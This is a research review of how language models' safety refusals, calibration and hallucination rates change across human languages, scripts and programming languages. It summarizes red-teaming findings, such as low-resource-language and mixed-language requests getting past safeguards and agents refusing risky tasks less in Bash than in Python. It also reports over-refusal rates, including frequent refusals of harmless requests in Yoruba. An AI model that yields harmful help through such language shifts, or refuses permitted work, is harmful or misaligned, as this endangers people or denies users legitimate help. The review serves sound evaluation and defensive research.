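The largest drop in refusals reported recently comes from a very small test. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) sent 14 harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash in each of four West African languages, along with matching requests in English. The requests covered physical harm, poisons, violence against particular targets, and harmful requests presented as historical or cultural research. The last two columns give the share of English refusals lost in each language, first as published and then as recalculated from the refusal rates.

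| Language | Refusal rate | Loss, as published | Loss, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Faruna defines the loss as

$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{EN}}$$

where $R_L$ is the refusal rate in language $L$ and $R_{EN}$ is the rate in English. The published scores are simple differences instead. For Igala, 0.90 − 0.35 is 0.55, but the formula gives 1 − 0.35/0.90 = 0.61. The refusal rates themselves are the safer figures to use.

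Part of the drop probably comes from the study's design. The English requests are blunt, while those in the other languages have a culturally familiar framing, such as folklore or history. Faruna wrote them this way because people in the region wouldn't necessarily phrase a request as an English speaker would. That is a good reason, but it means the framing changes along with the language. Faruna reports that framing also made the model more compliant in English and that language was the stronger influence, but gives no separate figures for the two. Sending the same framed requests in English would have separated the two effects.

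The grading can also miss refusals in other languages. A program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains one of ten English expressions or is shorter than 20 words, so a longer refusal written entirely in Yoruba would count as compliance, as Faruna acknowledges.

With 14 requests per language, each request changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. English and Igala differ by about eight requests, which is too many to attribute to chance. But Yoruba and Igala differ by only about three, which is not enough to support Faruna's conclusion that refusal follows the amount of training data in each language.

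A much larger set of tests now exists for African languages, but it comes with no results. The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, released on July 29, 2026, contains 4,216 tests in eight languages, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. It came from a competition run by the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, and Zindi, a platform for data scientists. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave, and about a tenth passed validation.

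Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the tests, Hausa for 21.6%, Yoruba for 14.1% and Igbo for 9.3%, with smaller shares for Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. Even Akan, at 3.2%, has about 135 tests, nearly ten times as many as Faruna used for each language. Participants wrote the tests, so the set can include local risks that translated tests would miss. Unsafe medical advice accounts for 7.7% of the tests.

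The organizers have not published failure rates for any model. These rates can't be inferred from the share of attempts that passed validation, because an attempt may have failed validation for reasons unrelated to the model's answer. The tests also weren't originally English prompts, so measuring a transfer gap with them would first require matching English versions.

### What Anthropic reports for its strongest models

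Before releasing a model, developers test which requests it refuses, and they publish the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without helping with the harm. Anthropic measured this rate through its programming interface (API), with no added instructions, and on its website, claude.ai, where standing instructions include guidance on safety.

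| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

These figures combine all seven languages, so they limit how large the gap between English and any other language can be, but don't give its size. If each language had the same number of requests, a language's failure rate could be at most seven times the combined rate, which would happen if every failure were in that language. The combined failure rate for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai is 0.47%, so no language's rate would be above about 3.3%. By the same reasoning, no language's over-refusal rate would be above about 2.4%.

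The limit on any one language's failure rate is much looser for the API. The combined rate there is 5.33%, so a single language's rate could be as high as 37%, though the failures are probably spread more evenly. Anthropic attributes most of the decline since Opus 5 to illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details anyway. The grading was deliberately strict and counted many answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use. On child safety, the model failed on only 0.10% of harmful requests through the API, so no single language's failure rate could exceed 0.7%.

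*Section 8*, part of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, also describes "minimal differences" in earlier results across the same seven languages, with 97.84% of responses harmless overall.

For well-resourced languages, Anthropic's recent models do much better than GPT-4 did in 2023. But all seven languages tested belong to the top two classes in Joshi and colleagues' classification. The tests omit classes 0 to 3, which include Indonesian, Hebrew, Yoruba and Zulu and together have about 3.4 billion speakers. According to the same card, the quality of Claude's output varies by language, which is a reason not to extend the results to untested languages.

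The figures are also one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models on November 9. They cover only one developer's models, so they don't show how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 handles requests in Hindi or Hausa. A table with separate refusal and over-refusal rates for each language would allow such comparisons without relying on bounds like those above.

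### Languages in a different script

A model may process the same Hindi request quite differently when it is typed in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, because language models split text into short strings of characters and the two spellings produce different strings. Romanized Hindi also has no standard spelling, so one word can appear in several forms. A model that learned to recognize harmful requests in Devanagari might miss them in Latin letters. It might instead recognize them better if the shared alphabet makes the text more like the English examples it learned from.

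The results so far suggest that refusals can fail even in a familiar script. Faruna found fewer refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, all usually written in Latin letters, though the reservations above apply. A non-Latin script also does not necessarily cause failures. Five of the seven languages in Anthropic's tests normally use one, and the failure rate on claude.ai was at most about 3.3% in every language tested. How much training a model has had in a language may therefore matter more than the script.

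Neither test isolates the effect of romanization. That would require sending the same harmful and harmless Hindi requests in both Devanagari and Latin script. The African benchmark provides little evidence on this because only one of its eight languages, Amharic, is normally written in a non-Latin script. Anthropic's card lists Hindi but doesn't give separate results for romanized Hindi, so its figures don't show how safely the model responds to people who type Hindi in Latin script.

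### Mixing languages in one request

Evidence on mixed languages comes mostly from deliberate attacks. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Song and colleagues combined several languages in a single request and bypassed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 in up to 67% of cases and GPT-4 in up to 40%. The effect depended on how distant the languages were from each other and how the prompt was built. The models are old, and the GPT-4 figure can't be compared directly with the 79% for translated requests because the studies used different methods.

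Hausa speakers who use English technical terms are mixing languages in an everyday way, which Lemofouet and colleagues point out is normal in many African communities. It isn't clear whether this would make refusal more or less likely. If the harmful term is in English, a model may recognize the request more easily than it would in pure Hausa. But if only the Hausa part makes the purpose clear, the model may treat the request as an innocent question about the English term.

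Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, borrows from Malay and Chinese. LionGuard 2 is a content filter trained on Singlish text and on kinds of harm specific to Singapore. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it outperformed commercial filters across 17 benchmarks, and that naively translated training data made it worse. Because LionGuard 2 is a separate filter, these results don't show how often a chatbot would refuse the same messages, but they suggest that safety tools for mixed speech need examples of how people actually talk.

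### Malicious code in different programming languages

When a request for a harmful program is written in English, changing the programming language, for example from Python to Racket, changes only a word or two. A model that understands one version should understand the other, so a difference in refusals would mean that the output language matters. This is a cleaner test than translating the request into Yoruba, which also changes how well the model understands it.

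Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, review thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests from 2023 to 2025. They compare the sets on ten features, but programming language isn't one of them, and they name the languages of only two sets. RedCode uses Python and Bash. JAWS-Bench covers nine languages and takes some of its requests from a third set, RMCBench.

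In *RMCBench* (2024), the prompts that contain existing malicious code cover nine widely used languages: C, C++, C#, Go, HTML with JavaScript, Java, PHP, Python and Bash. These prompts can't easily show whether refusal varies by language, because they use collected code rather than the same programs written in all nine languages. If a model refused more often in C than in PHP, the C samples might have been more obviously dangerous.

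One of the thirteen sets, *RedCode* (2024), holds the request fixed while changing the programming language. It tests whether coding agents will carry out risky operations, such as deleting a system file. It has 30 Python test cases for each of 25 risky scenarios. GPT-4 translated the code into Bash, and faulty translations were corrected by hand. Five scenarios had no workable Bash version, which left 600 Bash test cases in 20 scenarios. The variable names, files and intended effects stayed the same, so the same scripts could check the outcome in both languages.

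The agents usually refused less often in Bash than in Python. *RedCode* suggests that Python tasks might appear more complex or risky, or that the agents might know Python better and so be more cautious with it. If the second explanation is right, agents should refuse even less often in rarer languages.

The researchers gave a GPT-4 agent each task as code, as code with an added persuasive phrase, as a short English summary, and as a step-by-step English description. The gap between Python and Bash appeared in almost every format. This suggests that the agent wasn't merely struggling to read Bash, since the gap should then have vanished when the request was in English.

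This is only a partial test of transfer to rare languages. Bash is a common language, the models date from 2024, and some scenarios involve buggy code with no obvious malicious purpose. *RedCode* has a separate set of requests to write malware, but they are all in Python. So neither *RedCode* nor *RMCBench* tests whether a model that refuses to write malware in Python would also refuse in Racket or Gleam.

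Refusal rates may differ more between requests for prose and requests for code. Young and Moody describe their own unpublished tests on thirteen models built for programming. The models almost always refused to explain how to do something harmful, but were less likely to refuse matching requests for a program that would do it. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A model could pass a refusal test made up of questions and still write malicious code in the language it knows best.

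Whether a request includes code also affects refusal. According to Young and Moody, the eleven models in the RMCBench study refused 40% of requests to write malicious code from a description, but only 12% of those that supplied existing code to work on. In *RedCode*, a GPT-4 agent was less likely to refuse risky tasks described in English than the same tasks given as code. The studies tested different tasks, writing malware and running risky operations, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A comparison of Python and Racket would have to keep the task and format constant, or it might measure these effects instead of the effect of language.

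The sets also cover specialist fields poorly. By Young and Moody's approximate count, only one of the thirteen has a category for malicious firmware (software built into devices), with about 50 requests. Two sets cover attacks on hardware and two cover attacks on connected and embedded devices, while ransomware and spyware each appear in at least seven. A high refusal rate on these sets is therefore weak evidence about refusals in a specialist field such as industrial controllers, even if the request is in English and the program is in C.

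None of the thirteen sets reports how well independent graders agreed on what counted as a refusal. Rates from different sets also cannot be compared. Models refused 29% of requests on average in the RMCBench study and 61% of the plain requests in another set, MalwareBench, but the requests, models and grading methods all differed. Comparing a Python figure from one study with a Bash figure from another would be just as misleading.

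### Whether the harmful answers are any use

Critics of translated-prompt studies object that many attacks counted as successful produce unusable answers. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and gives useful harmful answers to the other 10. In a low-resource language it refuses only 50, but 30 of its answers are garbled and 20 are useful. The compliance rate rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, while the number of useful harmful answers only doubles. Refusal transfers poorly in this example, but the compliance rate overstates the added danger.

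*The Language Barrier* found that responses were less relevant in lower-resource languages, which partly supports the objection. Faruna gives four examples of harmful answers with real content, one from each West African language, but doesn't grade how useful the answers were across the whole test. Anthropic's measure doesn't count garbled answers as dangerous, because they don't help with the harm, so it can't show how many harmless responses were refusals and how many were failures of skill.

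A higher refusal rate can also make models look safer when they aren't. Lemofouet and colleagues summarize a study of 12 languages of the Indian subcontinent in which prompts that required a strict output format drew more refusals, but the attacks still worked.

Usefulness is easier to grade for code, because a program either runs or doesn't. *RedCode* sorts outcomes into rejections, failed attempts and successful attacks by checking the state of the computer after the agent finishes, so it doesn't depend on a model judge. JAWS-Bench goes further and checks in turn whether the agent complied, whether the answer was harmful, whether the code was valid and whether it ran. Young and Moody report that with written requests alone, agents accepted 61% of attacks on average, but only 27% resulted in code that ran from start to finish. In the hardest setting, where agents had to complete a malicious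 project spread over several files, about 75% of attacks succeeded on average, and 32% of the outputs were ready to use.

More than half of the accepted attacks in the first setting thus produced no working program, even in widely used languages. The share would probably be higher in a language like Gleam, where the models Giagnorio and colleagues tested mostly wrote invalid code. Counting only working malware could then make Gleam look safer than Python even if the model never refused a request in Gleam.

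That kind of safety depends on the model and its tools. The tools that let GPT-5.4 solve nearly all the problems in esoteric languages would presumably also help it finish a malicious program if it didn't refuse. Young and Moody note a similar pattern in RedCode's malware requests, where more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more sophisticated and effective programs.

Using a model to grade answers adds some uncertainty. MalwareBench uses a model judge to decide first whether an answer is a refusal and then, on a four-level scale, how good the malicious code is. It compared three judges with human experts on 300 answers. The best judge, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels about 80% of the time, and the other two matched them 67% and 69% of the time. Errors that large could hide a modest difference between two programming languages, or create one if the judge is more accurate in one of them.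 RedCode avoids this problem for programs by running the code, but an answer in Igala can't be checked that way, so a study needs graders who read the language.

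## Calibration and factual errors across human languages

A factual question usually has the same right answer in every language, which avoids some of the grading problems that affect translated harmful requests. If the question is multiple-choice, a researcher can mark the answer without reading the language. Most of the evidence on calibration across human languages comes from tests of this kind.

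### Calibration in more than 100 languages

The widest study, *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of human-translated questions. It used 1,000 exam questions in each of 15 languages from MMMLU, and 400 questions about short passages in each of 122 language varieties from Belebele. It measured a model's confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

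Besides expected calibration error (ECE), the study reports AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right. These are the MMMLU results:

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
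| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

ECE was lower in English for seven of the eight models, but the 95% confidence intervals for English and the other languages overlap for Phi, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. The drop in AUROC is more consistent, with overlapping intervals only for Olmo 3. It is also harder to fix, because rescaling doesn't change AUROC.

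Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and Qwen2.5's covers 29, and Qwen3 has the smaller gap in ECE. Wider language coverage may be the reason, although Qwen3 also had twice as much training text overall.

Llama 3 was underconfident overall outside English, with an average confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%, so its 23.1% does not indicate general overconfidence. Its confidence was below 50% on 79% of its correct answers, compared with 26% in English. Aya was overconfident in every language, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of about 49%.

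An independent check of the published figures turns up two problems with the Llama 3 results. Average confidence in Japanese was 24.0%, but the highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 can't be below 25%. Some of the model's probability must therefore have gone to words other than the four option letters, so part of its apparent doubt may be about how to format an answer. (The gap between English and other languages did persist when the researchers measured confidence in two other ways.)

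The other problem is that the ECE of 41.9% in Chinese, the worst of any language, is too high to be consistent with the other Chinese results. Llama 3 got 23.1% of the Chinese questions right, with an average confidence of 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones, so its ECE can't exceed 0.231 × 0.778 + 0.769 × 0.236, or about 36%. Leaving out Chinese lowers the average ECE for the other languages only to about 22%, so the main finding stands.

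Llama 3's lowest ECE outside English was 8.2%, in Yoruba. The model answered 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely above chance, with an average confidence of 29.4%. Its ECE was low because its confidence was close to its accuracy, but its AUROC was 58%, so its confidence hardly helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On Belebele, its ECE was likewise lower in Zulu (5.1%) than in German (13.4%), although it answered only 37% of the Zulu questions correctly, compared with 87% of the German ones. The study warns against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance. Its evidence that calibration improves with a language's share of web text comes from correlations with AUROC (0.66) and with the average squared error of the confidence scores (−0.59), not from ECE.

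Belebele also provides a little evidence about the effect of script. The results list Hindi and Arabic twice each, probably because the test includes versions in Latin letters, but the labels don't show which version is which. Llama 3's AUROC was 73% for one Hindi version and 72% for the other, despite a 10-point difference in accuracy. For the two Arabic versions, AUROC was 74% and 56%, and accuracy was 80% and 30%. If the lower scores are for Latin letters, romanization made the model's confidence slightly less reliable in Hindi and much less reliable in Arabic.

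### What remains of the gap at equal accuracy

The study doesn't match languages by accuracy, but its tables allow a rough comparison. For four of the models, at least one other language comes within about four points of English:

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 65.6% | 15.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5, French | 62.2% | 16.9% | 75.7% |
| Phi, English | 73.1% | 20.5% | 71.1% |
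| Phi, French | 68.9% | 17.1% | 71.6% |
| Aya, English | 57.4% | 20.7% | 74.7% |
| Aya, Portuguese | 53.5% | 27.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek, English | 47.1% | 9.1% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 43.1% | 16.1% | 69.0% |

At similar accuracy, the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) nearly disappears for Qwen2.5 and reverses for Phi, but a gap of about seven points remains for Aya and DeepSeek. Difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the gap in some models and little of it in others. Qwen2.5 was no worse calibrated in Arabic and Indonesian than in English, even though it was 11 points less accurate in those languages.

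A model can be equally accurate in several languages but better calibrated in some than in others, for reasons that have little to do with resources. Llama 3 got 50% to 52% of questions right in Portuguese, French, Spanish and Italian. Its AUROC was between 71% and 72% in all four, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But its confidence was on a different scale in each language, and its ECE ranged from 10.5% in Portuguese to 21.2% in Italian.

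None of these comparisons settles the matter for Swahili or Yoruba, where every model's accuracy was far below its accuracy in English.

### Why an earlier layer gives a better estimate

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in the smaller Llama 3. Each layer updates a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and an output step converts the last layer's numbers into a probability for each possible next word. The researchers applied the same step to every earlier layer. They always took the model's answer from the last layer, and used that answer's probability at each earlier layer as an alternative measure of confidence.

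In English, Llama 3's ECE fell steadily until the last layer. In most other languages, it reached its lowest point somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 onward, and then rose again. The pattern appeared in all eight families and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The proposed explanation is that the late-intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share, so a signal of doubt learned in English can apply to other languages. The last layers turn that meaning into the words of a particular language, and training mostly on English may have tuned them to English in a way that hurts other languages. This fits the results, but the study doesn't compare a model's layers before and after post-training. Aya's developers trained it for many languages, and its best layers also come before the last, so English-centered training is probably not the only cause.

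ECE alone can also make a layer look better than it is. Llama 3 answered 18% of Bengali math problems correctly, and one measure of its confidence had an ECE of 66.0% at the last layer but 1.6% at layer 23. A layer that was about 18% confident in every answer would have a similarly low ECE, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The study's method for combining layers, called LACE (language-aware confidence ensemble), gives stronger evidence that the earlier layers hold useful information. For each language, it works as follows:

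- have the model answer about 1,000 questions with known answers
- keep every layer whose ECE is lower than the last layer's
- average the probabilities from those layers
- if desired, rescale the result to match the model's past accuracy in that language

On new MMMLU questions, LACE cut Llama 3's average ECE from 22.4% to 6.0%, or 3.1% with rescaling. Before rescaling, it also raised AUROC from 64% to 73%, so the earlier layers helped separate right answers from wrong ones. For Aya, ECE fell from 24.4% to 11.4% but AUROC stayed at 68%, which suggests LACE mainly corrected the scale of Aya's confidence scores.

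Some of the benefit may come from treating each language separately. Averaging over the same set of layers for all languages reduced Llama 3's ECE to 11.8%. The researchers didn't test rescaling the last layer's confidence separately for each language, which would have shown how much the earlier layers add to that simpler fix.

LACE can also make calibration slightly worse in English. On free-form math answers, it lowered Llama 3's ECE from 38.4% to 19.3% in other languages but raised it from 14.8% to 18.1% in English. The method requires access to a model's internal layers, which most users of closed models don't have.

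### What a fixed threshold costs

Many applications act on a model's answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, and pass the rest to a person or a larger model. Du and colleagues measured the effect of setting that threshold in English. The 25 models in the study decide things like which tool to use or whether a message is harmful by choosing from a list of options, and they assign each option a probability.

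Each model's threshold was set so that 95% of accepted answers in English were right. On average, 85% of English answers were accepted. With the same thresholds in Tamil, 80% of answers were accepted, and only 90.0% of those were right. Out of 1,000 requests, an application using these thresholds would accept about 43 wrong answers in English and 80 in Tamil. Across the 13 other languages, the accuracy of accepted answers averaged 92.6%.

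Confidence did fall in the other languages, but by 1.8 points on average, while accuracy fell by 3.5. This corresponds to a $b$ of about one half in the earlier formula for a model that adjusts too little.

A higher threshold restores 95% accuracy in Tamil, but only 60% of answers meet it, so a person would have to handle 400 of every 1,000 requests, compared with 150 in English. The number is so high partly because confidence also separates correct from incorrect answers less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 85.3% against 89.5% in English. Setting the threshold takes relatively little data. With 200 labeled examples per language, accuracy on new questions returned to 94.7% on average, and with 500 it reached 94.9%.

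The averages conceal large differences between tasks. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so the models adjusted correctly. On safety tasks in Swahili, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. On one of those tasks, detecting toxicity in human-translated text, accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili than in English. A filter that blocks harmful messages using a threshold set for English could therefore be much less reliable in Swahili.

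The method of translation also affects measured accuracy. When the researchers had a language model translate questions that people had already translated, accuracy rose in all 23 comparisons. On Belebele, the average gap with English fell from 4.7 points to 1.1. A test that relies on machine translation may therefore understate the gap that speakers of the language experience.

Du and colleagues also compared three base models before and after the training that turned them into decision models. The table shows the change in accuracy between English and Tamil, and the average increase in overconfidence across all 13 languages, in percentage points.

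| Base model | Tamil accuracy, before | Tamil accuracy, published models | Overconfidence, before | Overconfidence, published models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | −3.9 | −4.0 | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | −16.3 | −4.6 | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | −21.4 | −15.4 | +2.5 | +1.8 |

The loss of accuracy comes largely from the base model, while later training mainly improves calibration. Gemma 4 is the clearest example. After training, its accuracy loss hardly changed, but its overconfidence grew only about half as much. The published Qwen3.5 models are an exception, since they lost far less accuracy in Tamil than their base did. The researchers couldn't reproduce that improvement in their own training runs, and Qwen's developers haven't disclosed their data.

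These results seem to conflict with the idea that post-training harms calibration outside English, but the two kinds of training differ. Training a decision model rewards accurate probabilities directly, while preference training rewards answers that people like. Other experiments suggest that instruction tuning can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

A shared confidence threshold can also distribute help unevenly across languages. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a small model passes its least confident answers to a larger one. When they ranked answers in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu together, the share passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference while reducing overall accuracy only slightly. But on hard knowledge questions, choosing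 which answers to pass on by confidence was hardly better than choosing at random, because the small models were often confident and wrong.

### Do models hallucinate more in low-resource languages?

Multiple-choice tests can't measure how often a model makes things up when it writes freely. Two studies of written answers reach opposite conclusions about whether models do this more often in low-resource languages.

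*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 open models from six families on 51,133 questions in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote the questions from articles in each language's Wikipedia, and the models answered from memory. A detector compared each answer with the article and flagged tokens (words or pieces of words) that looked wrong. Averaged over languages, each model hallucinated 7% to 12% of its tokens. The rate was highest in Hebrew, at 16.8%, and lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8%, although Sindhi has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles. Rates did not correlate with a language's share of web text or its number of Wikipedia articles.

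*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) introduces a test called MultiWikiQHalluA and uses it to evaluate five models in four languages. Each model answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a detector flagged tokens in the answers that the passages didn't support. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Language | Share of tokens flagged | Share of answers with any flagged token |
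|---|---|---|
| English | 1–3% | 1–7% |
| German | 3–9% | 4–17% |
| Danish | 7–17% | 8–52% |
| Icelandic | 15–36% | 18–60% |

For every model, the share of flagged tokens rose in the same order, from English to German to Danish to Icelandic.

#### Length and the unit counted

Differences in answer length can reverse a comparison of hallucinations between languages. In the 30-language study, models wrote longer answers in languages they were better at. If a model hallucinates 8% of its tokens in both German and Sindhi, a 300-token German answer contains 24 hallucinated tokens and a 100-token Sindhi answer contains eight. Counting per answer makes German look worse, although the rate per token is the same.

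But length can't explain the whole conflict, because Thoresen and Smart also found higher rates per token in Danish and Icelandic. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) also supports their findings. It counted facts instead of tokens and found that as a language's resources declined, models stated fewer facts and a smaller share of those facts were true.

#### The detectors

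Obaid ul Islam and colleagues corrected for their detector's mistakes with this formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{P \times H}{R \times N}$$

$H$ is the number of flagged tokens and $N$ is the total number of tokens. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall, $R$, is the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, about 60 of the flagged tokens are wrong. Those 60 are three quarters of all the wrong tokens, so the estimate is 80 wrong tokens, or 8% of the total.

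To measure precision and recall, the researchers mostly used answers in which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. They also had people label answers in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The detector scored much lower against the human labels, but the final rates from the two sets of labels were strongly correlated (0.83). All five languages are high-resource, so this check doesn't show that the correction works in Sindhi.

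The formula has another weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss. Precision depends on how common errors are, and answers with inserted errors probably contain more errors than ordinary answers. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong tokens and 5% of correct ones. In test answers where 30% of tokens are wrong, its precision is 86%. If the true error rates in two languages are 5% and 15%, using that precision in the formula gives estimates of about 10% and 18%. The threefold difference shrinks to less than twofold, which would make any link between error rates and resources harder to detect.

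Thoresen and Smart made no such correction, so their rates include every false alarm. They report their chosen detector's accuracy only in Danish and German, where it was about 90%, and acknowledge that it may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. If the detector wrongly flagged 15% of correct Icelandic tokens, those errors alone would account for most of the better models' rate. Thoresen and Smart also note that models split text in lower-resource languages into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to flag something in each answer.

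Language models used as graders can also hide real differences. The grader in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers) of 77.4% in a pilot. If it had the same error rate on both, a true 30-point difference in accuracy between two languages would appear as about 16 points.

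#### Tasks, models and languages

The two studies also test different abilities. A model that misreads an Icelandic passage may invent an answer even though the passage contains the correct one, so Thoresen and Smart's results partly measure reading skill. In the 30-language study, the questions differed between languages, and a Sindhi article may have prompted easier questions than a Hebrew one.

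Four languages is a small sample, and Icelandic could be unusually hard for these models. The 30-language study covers more languages but tests only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It also reports that models supporting more languages hallucinated more (a correlation of 0.88), but the significance level implies only about five data points, so this is weak evidence.

Older results mostly suggest that models hallucinate less in languages with more resources. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found this pattern in machine translation, with some exceptions. It also found that a small model trained equally on all language pairs hallucinated less in low-resource languages than the larger model it had learned from. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) found lower hallucination rates in Mandarin than in Hindi and Farsi.

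Models probably make more factual errors when asked the same questions in low-resource languages. The 30-language study is good evidence that per-token error rates don't simply follow the size of a language's Wikipedia, but weaker evidence that language makes no difference.

### Separating the language from the subject

A Yoruba speaker may get a wrong answer because the model handles Yoruba badly or because it never learned the fact. In November 2026, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, separated the two causes by asking 100 questions about official statistics, such as fertility rates, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was as follows:

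| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores on Nigerian questions by nine points, while switching from American to Nigerian questions in English lowered scores by 30. The researchers conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. But switching to Yoruba eliminated a similar share of the correct answers for all three countries, between 44% and 47%. The drop in points was therefore smaller on Nigerian questions mainly because the models answered fewer of them correctly in English.

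Stronger models were better at the languages but not at the facts. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored 28% or 29% on Nigerian statistics in English and 19% to 24% in Yoruba. No model exceeded 31% in any language, although these three scored 66% to 79% on British and American statistics. With 100 questions per language, differences of a few points between these models could be chance. One of the strongest models, tested in English on all 54 African countries, answered 98% of the politics questions correctly but only 26% of the statistics questions, much as the theory of rare facts predicts.

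Asking for the answer in English instead of Yoruba raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, so expressing the answer was not the main difficulty. The researchers go too far in inferring that a model that fails in Yoruba doesn't know the fact. The model still had to understand a Yoruba question, and it answered more of the same questions correctly when they were in English.

### Abstention and accuracy have to be read together

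A model can have a low hallucination rate in a language because it knows the answers or because it often says that it doesn't. In the following invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions in English and Yoruba:

| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong | 25 | 15 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | 65 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 25% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 26% | 43% |
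| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 83% | 19% |

The model's hallucination rate is lower in Yoruba than in English by the first and third measures. The model admits ignorance more readily in Yoruba, which counts in favor of its honesty. But it answers only about a third of the time in Yoruba, and those answers are more likely to be wrong than its English ones. A single hallucination rate could therefore support either a favorable or an unfavorable verdict, depending on the measure.

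Models plausibly abstain often in Yoruba. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused an average of 9.9% of harmless requests across six low-resource languages, but 6.5% when Yoruba is excluded, which implies a rate of about 27% in Yoruba. The requests came from a safety test, so the refusals may reflect misplaced caution rather than doubt about facts, but either would reduce the number of wrong answers.

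Newer models seem to refuse less often. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals of open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. This helps users if the answers are right, but it also means that the two newer models almost never declined to answer for lack of knowledge.

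A missing answer can be a formatting failure rather than an abstention. In *Kaleidoscope* (2025), a set of exam questions with images, missing answers were concentrated in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Some were refusals, but in other cases models answered in a format that the grading software couldn't read.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable math problems in English, French and Greek, and measured how often they declined to answer each kind. With an ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models declined more of the unsolvable problems and fewer of the solvable ones in Greek than in English. Adapting models to a particular language made them decline both kinds more often, which suggests that it made them more willing to abstain in general but no better at judging when to. This would have looked like an improvement if the test had included only unsolvable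 problems.

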